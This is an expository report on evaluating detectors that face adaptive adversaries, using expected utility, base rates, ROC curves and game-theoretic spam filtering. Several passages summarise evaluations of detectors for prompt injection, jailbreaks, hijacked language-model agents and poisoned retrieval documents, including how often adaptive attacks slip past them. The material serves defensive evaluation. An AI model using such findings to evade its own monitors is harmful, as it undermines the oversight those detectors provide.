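# Evaluating learners that face adversaries: expected utility and multi-objective evaluation

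## What is measured when a learner faces an adversary

Spam filters, intrusion detectors, fraud detectors and the programs that screen a language model's inputs all learn from data, and people try to defeat them all. Evaluating such a system means estimating how well it will serve its operator during those attempts. Here, the *learner* is the system under evaluation together with the operator who sets its thresholds. The *adversary* is a person or program that acts on the learner's inputs or data for its own ends.

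Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, ask which of two intrusion detectors a company should buy. These are programs that watch computers or a network and raise an alarm at signs of a break-in. The vendors keep their algorithms private, so the company can only run tests. The tests show with high confidence that the first detector catches one-tenth more attacks than the second but raises a hundred times more false alarms.

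The test results alone don't show which detector the company should choose. A hundred times as many false alarms would be a nuisance if the second detector raises one a month, but would overwhelm the security team if it raises fifty a day. The company also needs to know how often anyone attacks it, and what a missed attack and a wasted investigation each cost.

### Outcomes, rates and utilities

A detector that either raises an alarm or stays silent has four possible outcomes.

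| | No alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless input | correct pass | false alarm |
| Attack | miss | detection |

The *detection rate*, $P_D$, is the share of attacks that the learner flags. The *false alarm rate*, $P_{FA}$, is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. The *base rate*, $p$, is the share of all inputs that are attacks. Many detectors compute a score for each input and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold, so lowering the threshold produces more detections but also more false alarms.

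A *utility* is a number for how good an outcome is for one party, and a cost is a negative utility. *Expected utility* is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. As an example with invented figures, suppose the company buying a detector sees a million events, of which 100 are attacks ($p$ = 0.0001). The first detector catches 88% of attacks and flags one in 100 harmless events. The second catches 80% of attacks and flags one in 10,000 harmless events. For the company, a missed attack has a utility of −1,000, a false alarm has a utility of −10, and the other two outcomes have a utility of zero.

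| | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total utility | Expected utility per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 12 | 9,999 | −111,990 | −0.112 |
| Second detector | 20 | 100 | −21,000 | −0.021 |
| No detector | 100 | 0 | −100,000 | −0.100 |

The second detector has a much higher expected utility than the first, which is worse than buying nothing. But these results depend on the cost of a missed attack and the frequency of attacks, which the tests did not measure. If a missed attack costs more than about 12,400, the first detector is the better buy. The same is true at the original costs if attacks are a hundred times more common, since the first detector's expected utility is then about −1.3 per event and the second's is about −2.0.

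### Why accuracy on a fixed test set misleads

Evaluators usually score a classifier by running it on a stored set of labelled examples and reporting its accuracy, the share it gets right. In the example above, having no detector at all is 99.99% accurate, which is higher than either product, because it is wrong only about the 100 attacks.

Rare attacks cause this, and they also make alarms hard to trust. The share of alarms that are real, which researchers call *precision*, follows from Bayes' theorem:

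$$\frac{P_D\,p}{P_D\,p + P_{FA}(1-p)}$$

When $p$ is tiny, precision depends mostly on the false alarm rate. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated precision for a hypothetical site with a few dozen machines, a million log records a day and two intrusions a day that touch ten records each, which gives $p$ = 2 × 10⁻⁵. With perfect detection and a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, 66% of alarms are real. At one in 1,000, about 2% are. Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% matters much less, reducing precision only from 66% to 58% at the stricter false alarm rate. Axelsson expected staff to stop responding to alarms well before precision fell to 2%. He had no experiments on security staff and relied on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, so the exact point at which security staff would stop is a guess.

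The same arithmetic applies to detectors built for language models. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers detectors meant to notice when an attacker has taken over an agent, a language model that acts through software tools. One of them has an AUROC of 0.879. AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots $P_D$ against $P_{FA}$ as the threshold moves, and it equals the chance that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless input. Even with that AUROC, the detector's precision is only 0.076 when 2% of runs are attacks and the operator sets the threshold to catch 80% of them. That is 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

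The false alarm rate $P_{FA}$ depends on which harmless inputs the tester collects, and a single value doesn't show what mix was used. At that same threshold, the detector flags about 12% of ordinary benign runs, 39% of "hard negatives" (roughly, harmless inputs that are hard to tell from attacks) and 22% of failed attacks.

Some evaluators have responded by reporting the detection rate at a fixed, low false alarm rate. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of detectors for prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text the model will read), uses a false alarm rate of 1% because benign tool outputs far outnumber injected ones in deployment. This is an improvement on AUROC, though 1% may still be too high. If one output in a thousand carries an injection, about nine in ten alarms will be false even if the detector catches every injection. The evaluation also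 picks each threshold on the same benign examples it then scores, which favours the detectors, as the paper acknowledges, because an operator has to choose the threshold in advance. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), on detectors of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), recommends reporting the detection rate separately for each family of attacks, along with the actual false alarm rate on traffic like the deployment's.

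Accuracy misleads even when attacks are the majority, as they often are in spam filtering, because the share of spam in the test set differs from the share in the inbox. A filter that beats another when 80% of mail is spam may lose to it when the share is 40%. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, notes that the share in research datasets ranged from 16.6% to 88.2%. He combined one person's spam with another's saved legitimate mail and estimated that the share varied from about 67% to 99% across the weeks of 2002. One user's daily share ranged from 32% to 90% in a single month.

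Accuracy also weights every error equally. For this reason, Fawcett calls it "unrealistic and misleading" as a measure of spam filters. Letting a spam message through causes slight irritation, while silently deleting a real message can do serious harm. In intrusion detection, a missed attack is often worse than a false alarm. Cárdenas and colleagues give the case of a government network that cannot tolerate an undetected intrusion and has enough staff to sort through false alarms. The harm from an error also varies between users of the same product. A false alarm matters much less if the filter moves suspect mail to a folder that the user later checks than if the server deletes it. Researchers mostly don't know how harmful each error is, and the ones Fawcett surveys chose stand-in values. One spam filter's author effectively counted a lost message as twice as bad as a delivered spam, and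 another group tried ratios of 1, 10 and 100.

The last problem with a fixed test set is that it does not change when the adversary does. An *adaptive adversary* chooses its attack after learning something about the defence. When filters began to search for words such as "viagra", spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra", and when filters began to weigh all the words in a message, spammers added ordinary English. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, distinguish this from ordinary drift, in which data change over time for reasons unconnected with the classifier. Spammers change their messages in response to the filter, so deploying it helps make its test results obsolete. Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, point out that the news articles in Reuters-21578, a standard collection for testing text classifiers, were not written to evade a classifier.

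According to Cárdenas and colleagues, an intruder can change all three rates, up to a point. He changes $p$ by attacking more or less often, lowers $P_D$ with new attacks or attacks that mimic normal behaviour, and raises $P_{FA}$ by sending harmless-looking packets crafted to set off alarms. Dalvi and colleagues, however, let the adversary alter only malicious inputs. Vorobeychik (2023), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, treats this as the standard form of a detection problem, since the sender of a benign message does not want it flagged. That assumption is reasonable for spam, but less safe where an attacker gains by wearing out the people who answer the alarms.

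Cárdenas and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the choice between two detectors flips. They used logs from a 1998 test set built at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a crude detector of buffer overflows, which are attacks that feed a program more input than its memory can hold. The detector raised an alarm whenever a program ran with a buffer longer than a threshold. Two weeks of logs held 81,108 program runs and 13 attacks. A threshold of 399 caught all 13 with a false alarm rate of 0.000283, while a threshold of 773 caught 10 with no false alarms. With a loss of 850 for each miss and 100 for each false alarm, the lower threshold had the lower average loss, 0.028 per run against about 0.031.

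Cárdenas and colleagues then treated three other weeks of logs as the period of operation. The cost of the 399 threshold rose to 0.069, even though attacks had become rarer, which should have lowered it. It rose because ordinary programs had run with long strings and the detector missed more attacks. They chose a threshold again, assuming an intruder who gets a tenth of his attacks past the detector and provokes some extra false alarms. This time they picked 773, and its cost in the operating weeks was 0.027.

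This result supports only limited conclusions. With 13 attacks, one more catch by the 773 threshold would have reversed the original choice. Nobody was adapting to the detector, because the logs already existed and the "operating" weeks came before the evaluation weeks. The experiment shows that a modest change in the data can reverse a purchasing decision. It only assumed an adversary, and in this case that assumption led to the better threshold.

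### Joint outcomes

An adversary who disguises an attack usually weakens it, so the harm depends on what the adversary does as well as on whether the learner catches the attack. So far this report has counted attacks only as caught or missed, but an evaluation should measure the *joint outcome*, the combined result of the learner's decision and the adversary's action.

Suppose a spammer who sells pills has three drafts of a message (the numbers here are invented). The plain offer makes ten sales per million copies delivered, but the filter delivers only 5% of them. A watered-down version, with the product's name misspelt and the price left out, makes four sales per million delivered, and the filter delivers 60%. The third draft, an example from *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* (Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton, 2010), is a call for papers from an academic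 journal. The filter delivers nearly every copy, but it makes no sales. Per million messages sent, the drafts make 0.5, 2.4 and 0 sales, so the spammer sends the watered-down one. Under the general rule given by Dalvi and colleagues, the adversary leaves a message unaltered when the loss from altering it is greater than the gain from fooling the filter.

A test that records only "delivered" or "blocked" counts the call for papers as the filter's worst failure, although the spammer gets nothing from it. It also shows a detection rate of only 40% against the mail the spammer now sends. That sounds poor, but the filter has reduced his sales to 2.4 per million, from the ten he would have made by sending the plain offer with no filter in place.

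Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues describe a starker case, in which a detector raises an alarm when a computer sends more e-mails than some threshold. An attacker responds by slowing down spam-sending malware until it stays just under the threshold, which the operator can't lower further without flagging too many innocent machines. The detector might then catch almost none of the infected machines but still limit how much spam each one sends. Whether that is good enough depends on the amount of spam, which the detection rate doesn't measure.

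Present-day attacks on language models also have joint outcomes, because an injected instruction that gets past the detector may still fail to work on the model. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), the attack success rate (here, the share of attack attempts that work on the model behind the detector) was 0.39 to 0.44 among the attacks that two production detectors missed. Counting every miss as harm would overstate the harm by more than a factor of two. The attacks the detectors caught had about the same success rate, 0.37 to 0.46, so the missed attacks were not noticeably weaker. The two detectors missed between 53% and 68% of the attacks that worked on the model.

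Research on evasion often ignores that changing an attack to avoid detection can weaken it. Vorobeychik observes that the most common attacker models penalize an attacker only for how far he moves the input from its original form, and ignore whether the malicious payload still works. He adds that researchers widely understand this but use the models anyway. An evaluation based on these models may count attacks that no spammer or intruder would bother to send.

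### One objective or a tradeoff curve

The buyer therefore cares about at least two quantities, and improving one tends to worsen the other. Cárdenas and colleagues name two general ways to handle this. The evaluator can combine the criteria into a single objective, such as expected cost, and choose the system that does best on it, or plot the criteria against each other, as in a ROC curve, and compare systems along the resulting curve.

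Single-objective and multi-objective evaluation are both in current use. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) uses a single objective to evaluate defences against poisoned documents, which an attacker plants where a language model will retrieve them. It assigns separate weights to passing a malicious document, blocking a good one and sending a document to review, and minimises the total expected harm. Without a weight on review, the system could send every document there. The weight of a miss relative to a false block is "a governance input" for the people in charge to decide, and the analysis tries ratios of 1, 5, 10 and 20. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), on guardrails for tool-using agents, leans towards multi-objective evaluation. Its reporting rules call for the full ROC curve, not just the area under it, and the uncertainty in the rates of misses and false blocks.

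A single objective always produces a ranking, but someone has to supply the costs and the base rate. Accuracy is also a single objective. It weights both errors equally and takes its base rate from whatever mix of examples is in the test set. A tradeoff curve can be drawn without costs, and Cárdenas and Baras recommend one where the tradeoff is "a qualitative judgment best left to the user". However, the curve may not show that one detector is best. One detector *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both rates and better on one. Neither of the company's two detectors dominates the other, because each is better on one rate.

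Cárdenas and colleagues call the two approaches complementary, as the invented figures above illustrate. From the rates alone, the company knows that one detector catches eight more attacks per million events and the other raises about 9,900 fewer false alarms. By calculating expected utility, it learns that the first detector is better if a missed attack costs more than about 12,400. A company that can only estimate that cost as somewhere between 20,000 and 50,000 can't calculate an exact utility, but it can still choose the first detector because the whole range is above 12,400.

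## Expected cost when the attacks stay fixed

The company buying an intrusion detector needed a cost for a missed attack and a cost for a false alarm. Correct decisions can also have a cost, because a team that catches an intruder still has to spend time dealing with him. Cárdenas and colleagues therefore assign a cost to each of the four outcomes and compute the expected cost. Their basic method assumes that attackers don't react to the detector, so the base rate, detection rate and false alarm rate all stay at the values measured in testing.

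### From four costs to one number

In $C(i,j)$, $i$ is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless event, and $j$ is 1 if the detector raises an alarm and 0 if it doesn't.

| | No alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless event | $C(0,0)$, usually zero | $C(0,1)$, a needless response |
| Attack | $C(1,0)$, the damage from a miss | $C(1,1)$, a justified response |

An operator who counts a caught attack as a profit can make $C(1,1)$ negative. On average, a harmless event costs

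$$R_0 = C(0,0)(1-P_{FA}) + C(0,1)P_{FA}$$

and an attack costs

$$R_1 = C(1,0)(1-P_D) + C(1,1)P_D$$

If both errors cost 1 and correct decisions cost nothing, $R_0$ is the false alarm rate and $R_1$ is the miss rate, $1-P_D$. (Cárdenas and colleagues write "detection rate" for the latter, which is a slip.) Attacks make up a share $p$ of all events, so the expected cost per event is

$$E = (1-p)R_0 + pR_1$$

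The company's first detector catches 88% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless events. A false alarm costs 10 and a miss costs 1,000, so the expected cost is $R_0 = 0.1$ per harmless event and $R_1 = 120$ per attack. At a base rate of 0.0001, the overall expected cost is about 0.112 per event. False alarms contribute about 0.100 of that 0.112, even though an average attack costs 1,200 times as much as an average harmless event.

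### Lines of equal cost

An operator who can move the threshold has to choose one point on the ROC curve. Multiplying out the expected cost makes the choice easier to see:

$$E = (1-p)C(0,0) + p\,C(1,0) + (1-p)[C(0,1)-C(0,0)]P_{FA} - p[C(1,0)-C(1,1)]P_D$$

The terms without $P_{FA}$ or $P_D$ are the cost of having no detector. The $P_{FA}$ term is what false alarms add to that cost, and the $P_D$ term is what detections save. Two settings cost the same when the extra false alarms at one of them exactly use up the savings from its extra detections, which happens when

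$$\frac{\Delta P_D}{\Delta P_{FA}} = \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{C(0,1)-C(0,0)}{C(1,0)-C(1,1)} = \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{1}{C}$$

Here $C$ is the extra cost of a miss divided by the extra cost of a false alarm. On a ROC plot, settings with equal cost therefore lie on a straight line with this slope, and lower-cost settings lie on parallel lines further up and to the left. The operator finds the best setting by sliding the line down from the top left corner until it touches the detector's curve. The better of two detectors is the one whose curve touches the higher line.

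The company's figures give a $C$ of 100 and a slope of about 100, so each extra percentage point of false alarms must raise detection by about 100 points to be worthwhile. Moving from the company's second detector to its first raises detection by 8 points and false alarms by 0.99 points, a slope of only about 8, so the second detector has the lower expected cost.

Only the slope affects the choice of setting, so the operator doesn't need all four costs. When attacks are rare, doubling $C$ has almost the same effect on the choice as doubling $p$.

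### When to switch the detector off

Cárdenas and colleagues apply the method to the Columbia team's detector in the 1998 evaluation run for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The base rate was 6.52 × 10⁻⁵, or about 65 attacks per million sessions, which makes the slope $15{,}336/C$. When $C$ is 58.82, the slope is 261, and the best setting catches 67.5% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 0.000276.

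If the staff can't keep up with the alarms at that setting, Cárdenas and colleagues have the operators raise the cost they assign to a false alarm. This lowers $C$, steepens the line and moves the best setting towards fewer alarms. They plot the lines for $C = 10$ and $C = 2.5$. The table below gives the cost per million sessions of staying at the original setting, compared with having no detector. It counts a false alarm as one unit and a correct decision as zero.

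| $C$ | Slope | Cost at the original setting | Cost with the detector off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58.82 | 261 | 1,523 | 3,835 |
| 10 | 1,534 | 488 | 652 |
| 2.5 | 6,135 | 329 | 163 |

At this setting the detector catches 44 attacks and raises 276 false alarms per million sessions, so it is worth running only if a miss costs more than about 6.3 times as much as a false alarm. When $C$ is 2.5, running the detector doubles the expected cost. A stricter setting could lower the cost, but only if its detection rate were more than 6,135 times its false alarm rate. If no setting is that good, the best line touches the curve at (0, 0), where the detector never raises an alarm, and the operator should switch it off. Rarer attacks have the same effect, because they also steepen the line. Cárdenas and colleagues conclude that the operator must then change the environment, for example by hiring more staff,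 or buy a better detector.

In this scenario, the operators adjust $C$ until the number of alarms suits the staff. That is a sensible way to run a detector, but the resulting expected cost no longer estimates the money lost, so they can't use it to judge whether the detector is worth its price.

### The base-rate fallacy

The switch-off rule also applies to a single alarm. If correct decisions have zero cost, responding has a lower expected cost than ignoring the alarm when the odds that the alarm is real, multiplied by $C$, are greater than 1.

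The probability that an alarm signals a real attack is often much lower than people expect. Cárdenas and colleagues consider a detector that catches every attack and has a false alarm rate of 1%, when one event in 100,000 is an attack. For every 100,000 events, the detector raises one true alarm and about 1,000 false ones, so its precision is about 0.001.

The *base-rate fallacy* is the mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare attacks are. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

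However, a detector with low precision can still be useful. If only one in 1,000 alarms is real, responding to them is still worthwhile when a miss costs more than about 1,000 false alarms. A power station might accept that ratio, but a small office probably would not.

This calculation assumes that the thousandth false alarm costs the same as the first and that staff investigate both with equal care. If staff start to ignore alarms, as Axelsson expected, the operator's actual detection rate also falls. The formula leaves out this effect unless the evaluator measures the detector and its staff together.

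The base rate also depends on what counts as an event. At Axelsson's hypothetical site, each intrusion touches ten log records. An evaluator who treats each log record as an event but assigns the full cost of a break-in to every missed record will count the same damage up to ten times. According to Gu, Fogla and colleagues, in *Measuring Intrusion Detection Capability*, some detectors classify single packets and others classify whole flows of traffic, so the false alarm rates of two products may not be comparable.

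### Letting the operator overrule the detector

So far the operator has followed the detector's advice or switched it off. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, let him ignore an alarm or respond when there is none. They draw a decision tree in which the detector raises an alarm or stays silent, the operator responds or doesn't, and the event turns out to be an attack or harmless. Each path ends in a cost. They then work backwards from the costs, taking the average wherever chance decides and the cheaper branch wherever the operator decides. With correct decisions free and a false alarm costing 1, the result is

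$$\min\{Cp(1-P_D),\ (1-p)(1-P_{FA})\} + \min\{Cp\,P_D,\ (1-p)P_{FA}\}$$

The left-hand minimum covers events without an alarm. The operator can ignore them all and suffer the missed attacks, or respond to them all, which wastes a response on every harmless one. The right-hand minimum covers the same choice for events with an alarm.

Ulvila and Gaffney work through an example with a $C$ of 500 and a detector whose ROC curve resembles that of the Columbia system. They use the DARPA base rate of 43 attempted intrusions in 660,000 simulated sessions. The best setting catches 72% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 0.00015, and its expected cost per session is 0.009 times the cost of a false alarm. The operator should ignore every alarm if fewer than about one session in 15 million were an attack, and treat every session as an attack if more than 0.71% were.

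Ulvila and Gaffney also consider a detector modelled on EMERALD, another system in the DARPA evaluation. The Columbia-like detector dominates it, so a buyer who can have only one should never choose the EMERALD-like detector. Adding it to the Columbia-like detector still lowers the expected cost, as the costs at the DARPA base rate show. The figures for no detector and for the EMERALD-like detector alone follow from their formula and ROC points.

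| Detectors in use | Expected cost per session |
|---|---|
| None | 0.033 |
| EMERALD-like | 0.017 |
| Columbia-like | 0.009 |
| Columbia-like and EMERALD-like | about 0.005 |
| Two Columbia-like | under 0.003 |

With two detectors, the operator responds if either raises an alarm. At their best settings, the Columbia-like detector misses 28% of attacks and the EMERALD-like one misses 50%, so Ulvila and Gaffney multiply these rates and calculate that both miss 14%. This is valid only if the two detectors' misses are independent. If the EMERALD-like detector missed every attack that the Columbia-like one missed, it would add only false alarms. Two copies of the same product would miss the same attacks, so the last row of the table requires two detectors that work differently but perform equally well. Ulvila and Gaffney assume independence without testing it. They also take the ROC curves as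 given, though they note that an earlier critic had raised serious questions about how the DARPA evaluators constructed them.

### Costs inside "objective" scores

All these calculations need a value for $C$, and Gu and colleagues object that people usually set security costs subjectively. They propose a score that has no explicit costs, the *intrusion detection capability* or $C_{ID}$. It uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. $H(I)$ is the uncertainty about whether an event is an attack before anyone sees the detector's output, and $H(I|A)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The score is the share of the uncertainty that the detector removes:

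$$C_{ID} = \frac{H(I)-H(I|A)}{H(I)}$$

The score ranges from 0 for a useless detector to 1 for a perfect one. Gu and colleagues propose using it alongside cost analysis, especially where nobody has a clear model of the risks.

Gu and colleagues give the example of a detector that misses 10% of attacks and raises false alarms on 10% of harmless events, when one event in 100,000 is an attack. It scores 0.14. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% raises the score to 0.31, while cutting the miss rate to 1% raises it to only 0.18. They find this intuitive because harmless events are so much more common. But an operator for whom a miss costs more than 100,000 false alarms would gain more from the lower miss rate.

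Cárdenas and colleagues show that $C_{ID}$ does contain costs. $H(I)$ is the same at every setting, so the setting with the highest $C_{ID}$ is the one with the lowest $H(I|A)$. By definition, $H(I|A)$ is the average of $-\log \Pr[I|A]$. It is therefore an expected cost, with

$$C(i,j) = -\log \Pr[I=i \mid A=j]$$

Outcomes that seemed less likely given the detector's output cost more. For the Columbia detector at its best setting, a miss costs 15.53, a detection 2.85, a false alarm 0.216 and a correct pass almost nothing. No security team would assign a detection thirteen times the cost of a false alarm. These costs imply a $C$ of about 58.8, which matches the 58.82 in the DARPA example above.

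These costs also change with the detector under evaluation, which makes comparisons between products hard to interpret. For the company's two detectors, the formula gives a $C$ of about 750 for the first and 17 for the second, although the company's own ratio is 100 for both. Their $C_{ID}$ scores are 0.36 and 0.65, so a company that used $C_{ID}$ would buy the second detector. It would make the same choice if a miss cost 50,000, even though the first detector would then have the lower expected cost.

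Simpler scores also fix $C$. Accuracy sets it to 1. Cárdenas and colleagues take another score, $P_D - P_{FA}$, from earlier work on "sensitivity". Its lines of equal value have a slope of 1, so $C$ must equal $(1-p)/p$. At the DARPA base rate, an operator who maximises this score treats one miss as equal to 15,336 false alarms.

### Does a sound metric have to be linear?

In *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?*, Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2022) make the stronger claim that every sound metric is an expected utility with fixed utilities. In their argument, each classified item brings some utility, which depends on its true class and the classifier's output. The *confusion matrix* is the table of how often each output occurs with each true class, so the average utility is the sum of its cells, each multiplied by the corresponding utility. This sum is *linear* in the confusion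 matrix because the utilities don't depend on the cells. A rational operator maximises expected utility, so a metric whose ranking of classifiers doesn't match that of any such sum must sometimes rank the worse classifier higher.

Accuracy and the detection rate pass this test. Precision, the F1 measure (which combines precision and the detection rate), and the area under the ROC curve fail it. Ulvila and Gaffney reject the area because a detector's value also depends on the base rate and the costs of mistakes. Gu and colleagues object that the area covers every possible setting of a detector, while an operator uses only one.

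Dyrland and colleagues illustrate the danger with an invented factory that sorts components into long-lived and short-lived. Classifier B has an accuracy of 75% and an F1 of 0.77, against 62% and 0.59 for classifier A. But A earns the factory 3.5 per component, while B loses 3.5. The most expensive mistake, labelling a short-lived component as long-lived, costs 335, and B makes it on 18% of components compared with A's 15%. Accuracy is linear but still leads to the wrong choice here, so passing the test is not enough. The detection rate also passes, but an operator who maximised it alone would flag everything.

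Balanced accuracy, the average of $P_D$ and $1-P_{FA}$, ranks detectors in the same order as $P_D - P_{FA}$, which is equivalent to ranking them by expected cost with $C$ equal to $(1-p)/p$. For an operator who has that cost ratio, it ranks every pair correctly on that test set. Dyrland and colleagues reject the metric because its implied utilities change with the share of each class, and their conclusion that it misranks some classifiers in every problem is too strong. The metric is still flawed because it sets the cost ratio from the base rate, when the operator should choose it.

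Ulvila and Gaffney's formula is another difficult case, because it is derived from expected cost but its minimums make it non-linear in the detector's confusion matrix. Suppose 1% of sessions are attacks and $C$ is 500. The expected cost per session is 1.40 if the operator follows the Columbia-like detector and 2.40 if the operator follows the EMERALD-like one. Responding to every session costs only 0.99, so neither detector lowers the operator's expected cost. A linear score on their outputs would still rank one well above the other. Expected cost is linear in the confusion matrix if the matrix records the operator's responses instead of the detector's alarms. Dyrland and colleagues' result therefore applies to final decisions, and to a detector only if someone always acts on its output.

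Limits on staff time raise a harder objection. A team that can investigate fifty alarms a day has a real reason to value the fifty-first differently, although Dyrland and colleagues argue that a utility which depends on how often an outcome occurs usually reflects a cognitive bias, such as overvaluing a class because it is rare. The evaluator can keep expected utility by valuing whole days instead of single events, but the result will generally not be linear in the confusion matrix.

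Every form of the metric needs utilities, which operators may get wrong. Dyrland and colleagues simulated such errors with a million random pairs of confusion matrices and random "true" utilities, scaled from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. Ranking by accuracy, the best of the common metrics they tried, misordered 8.7% of the pairs, while using utilities with random errors (standard deviation 0.1) misordered only 4%.

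That result is encouraging for ordinary classification, but it may not extend to rare attacks. The simulation spread the class shares evenly between 0 and 1, whereas attacks may be fewer than one event in 10,000. Utility errors of 0.1 can also change $C$ greatly when misses are much worse than false alarms. If $C$ is 500 and both correct outcomes have a utility of 1, a miss has a utility of 0 and a false alarm 0.998. Misjudging the false alarm's utility as 0.9 reduces $C$ to 10.

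How much such a mistake raises expected cost depends on the choices available. At the DARPA base rate, an operator who tuned Ulvila and Gaffney's Columbia-like detector for a $C$ of 10 would catch 66% of attacks instead of 72%. If the true ratio were 500, the expected cost per session would rise by about a fifth, from 0.0093 to 0.0111.

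## Expected utility when the attacker adapts

The calculations so far assume a fixed detection rate, but a spammer can lower it by rewording his messages, as long as he doesn't lose too many sales. Dalvi and colleagues describe this as a game in which the learner and the adversary each have utilities. An evaluator who can estimate both sets of utilities can predict how the spammer will respond to a filter, and score the filter against that response.

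### The spammer's calculation

In this game, $x$ is a message as its sender first wrote it, and $y$ is its true class, spam or legitimate. The spammer sends a version $A(x)$, which he may have altered, and the filter $f$ classifies whatever arrives. Legitimate senders alter nothing, so $A(x) = x$ for their messages. The learner's expected utility is

$$E_L = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\Big[u_L\big(f(A(x)),y\big) - \sum_{i \in M} V_i\Big]$$

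and the adversary's is

$$E_A = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\Big[u_A\big(f(A(x)),y\big) - W\big(x,A(x)\big)\Big]$$

$P(x,y)$ is the probability of each message, and $u_L$ and $u_A$ are the two sides' utilities for each combination of verdict and true class. $V_i$ is the cost of measuring attribute $i$, such as whether the message contains a certain word, and $M$ is the set of attributes the filter measures. Measuring costs almost nothing for e-mail, but in counter-terrorism it can require many staff. $W$ is the spammer's cost of changing $x$ into $A(x)$.

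$W$ appears only in the spammer's formula. The weakening of an attack therefore helps predict what the spammer will send, but it is not a term in the learner's score.

The filter in the experiments is naive Bayes, which treats each word as separate evidence for or against spam and adds the evidence up. It flags a message when the odds of spam exceed a threshold set by the learner's utilities. If a correct decision has a utility of 1, a missed spam message −1 and a lost legitimate message −10, the threshold is 5.5 to 1. If a lost legitimate message has a utility of −1,000 instead, the threshold is about 500 to 1.

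For each message that the filter would flag, the spammer looks for $x^*$, the cheapest altered version that would get through. He sends it only if the alteration costs less than $\Delta u_A$, the difference to him between a delivered message and a blocked one:

$$A(x)=\begin{cases}x^* & \text{if } f(x)=\text{spam and } W(x,x^*)<\Delta u_A\\ x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the spammer gains 20 in utility if his message is delivered and loses 1 for each word he adds, and each added word lowers the evidence for spam by half a unit. A message that is 6 units over the filter's threshold needs 12 extra words, so he adds them for a net gain of 8. A message that is 12 units over needs 24 extra words, which would lose him more than delivery is worth, so he sends it unchanged and the filter blocks it.

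Dalvi and colleagues' *adversary-aware* filter allows for this behaviour. For each incoming message, it finds the original spam messages that the spammer would have turned into that message and adds up their probabilities. For example, very little original spam contains a string of linguistics terms. But if the spammer would add such terms to disguise a sales pitch, a message that contains them is much more likely to be spam than the original data suggest.

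### The Ling-Spam experiment

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on Ling-Spam, which contains 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages sent to a linguistics mailing list. Their simulated spammer gained 20 units of utility for each delivered message and lost 1 for each word he added. The average utilities in the table below are calculated here from their error counts. Each correct decision adds 1, each delivered spam message subtracts 1, and each lost legitimate message subtracts the penalty. The total is then divided by 2,893, the number of messages.

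| Penalty for a lost message | Filter and spam | Spam delivered | Legitimate mail lost | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Naive Bayes, original spam | 94 | 2 | 0.93 |
| 10 | Naive Bayes, words added | 481 | 2 | 0.66 |
| 10 | Adversary-aware, words added | 93 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | Naive Bayes, original spam | 165 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | Naive Bayes, words added | 481 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | Adversary-aware, words added | 164 | 0 | 0.89 |
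| Any | No filter | 481 | 0 | 0.67 |

At a penalty of 10, naive Bayes blocked 387 spam messages before the spammer adapted and none afterwards. A test on the original messages would have scored the filter 0.93, even though it soon stopped working. Researchers who tested language-model defences in 2025 and 2026 similarly found that defences which stopped nearly every attack in a fixed set often failed once attackers designed new attacks against them.

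The filter caught no spam but still had an average utility of 0.66, because 83% of the mail in the collection is legitimate. Delivering everything without a filter would score slightly higher. In the team's second collection, which has 789 spam messages and 642 legitimate ones, delivering everything would score −0.10.

At a penalty of 1,000, naive Bayes scores 0.54 on the original spam, which is worse than no filter, because it lost one legitimate message. That message accounts for nearly all of the gap between naive Bayes and the adversary-aware filter, which scores 0.89. One error against none in 2,412 messages is weak evidence that the adversary-aware filter is safer for legitimate mail, but Dalvi and colleagues give a reason why it might be. A spammer who disguises his messages rarely sends one unaltered, so a suspicious-looking message with no sign of tampering is probably legitimate.

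The learner's average also leaves out the benefit of forcing the spammer to add 19 words to every message instead of two. An evaluator can show this difference by reporting $E_A$ beside $E_L$.

The results also depend on which alterations the spammer can make. In another test, he could only replace words with synonyms, also at a cost of 1 each. At a penalty of 10, he got 408 messages past naive Bayes and 164 past the adversary-aware filter, and the filters' average utilities were 0.71 and 0.88, respectively. The adversary-aware filter still did better, but it missed far more spam than naive Bayes had before the spammer adapted.

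All these tests give the adversary-aware filter an advantage. It has the spammer's exact utilities and costs, and it learned from undisguised spam. The spammer also believes he is facing ordinary naive Bayes.

### When both sides keep adapting

A real spammer would notice that his disguises had stopped working, so Dalvi and colleagues ran the added-words test for more rounds. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes copy of the current filter on that filter's decisions and chose his best response to the copy. The filter then adapted to that response. A *best response* is the action that gives a party its highest expected utility against a given action by the other party.

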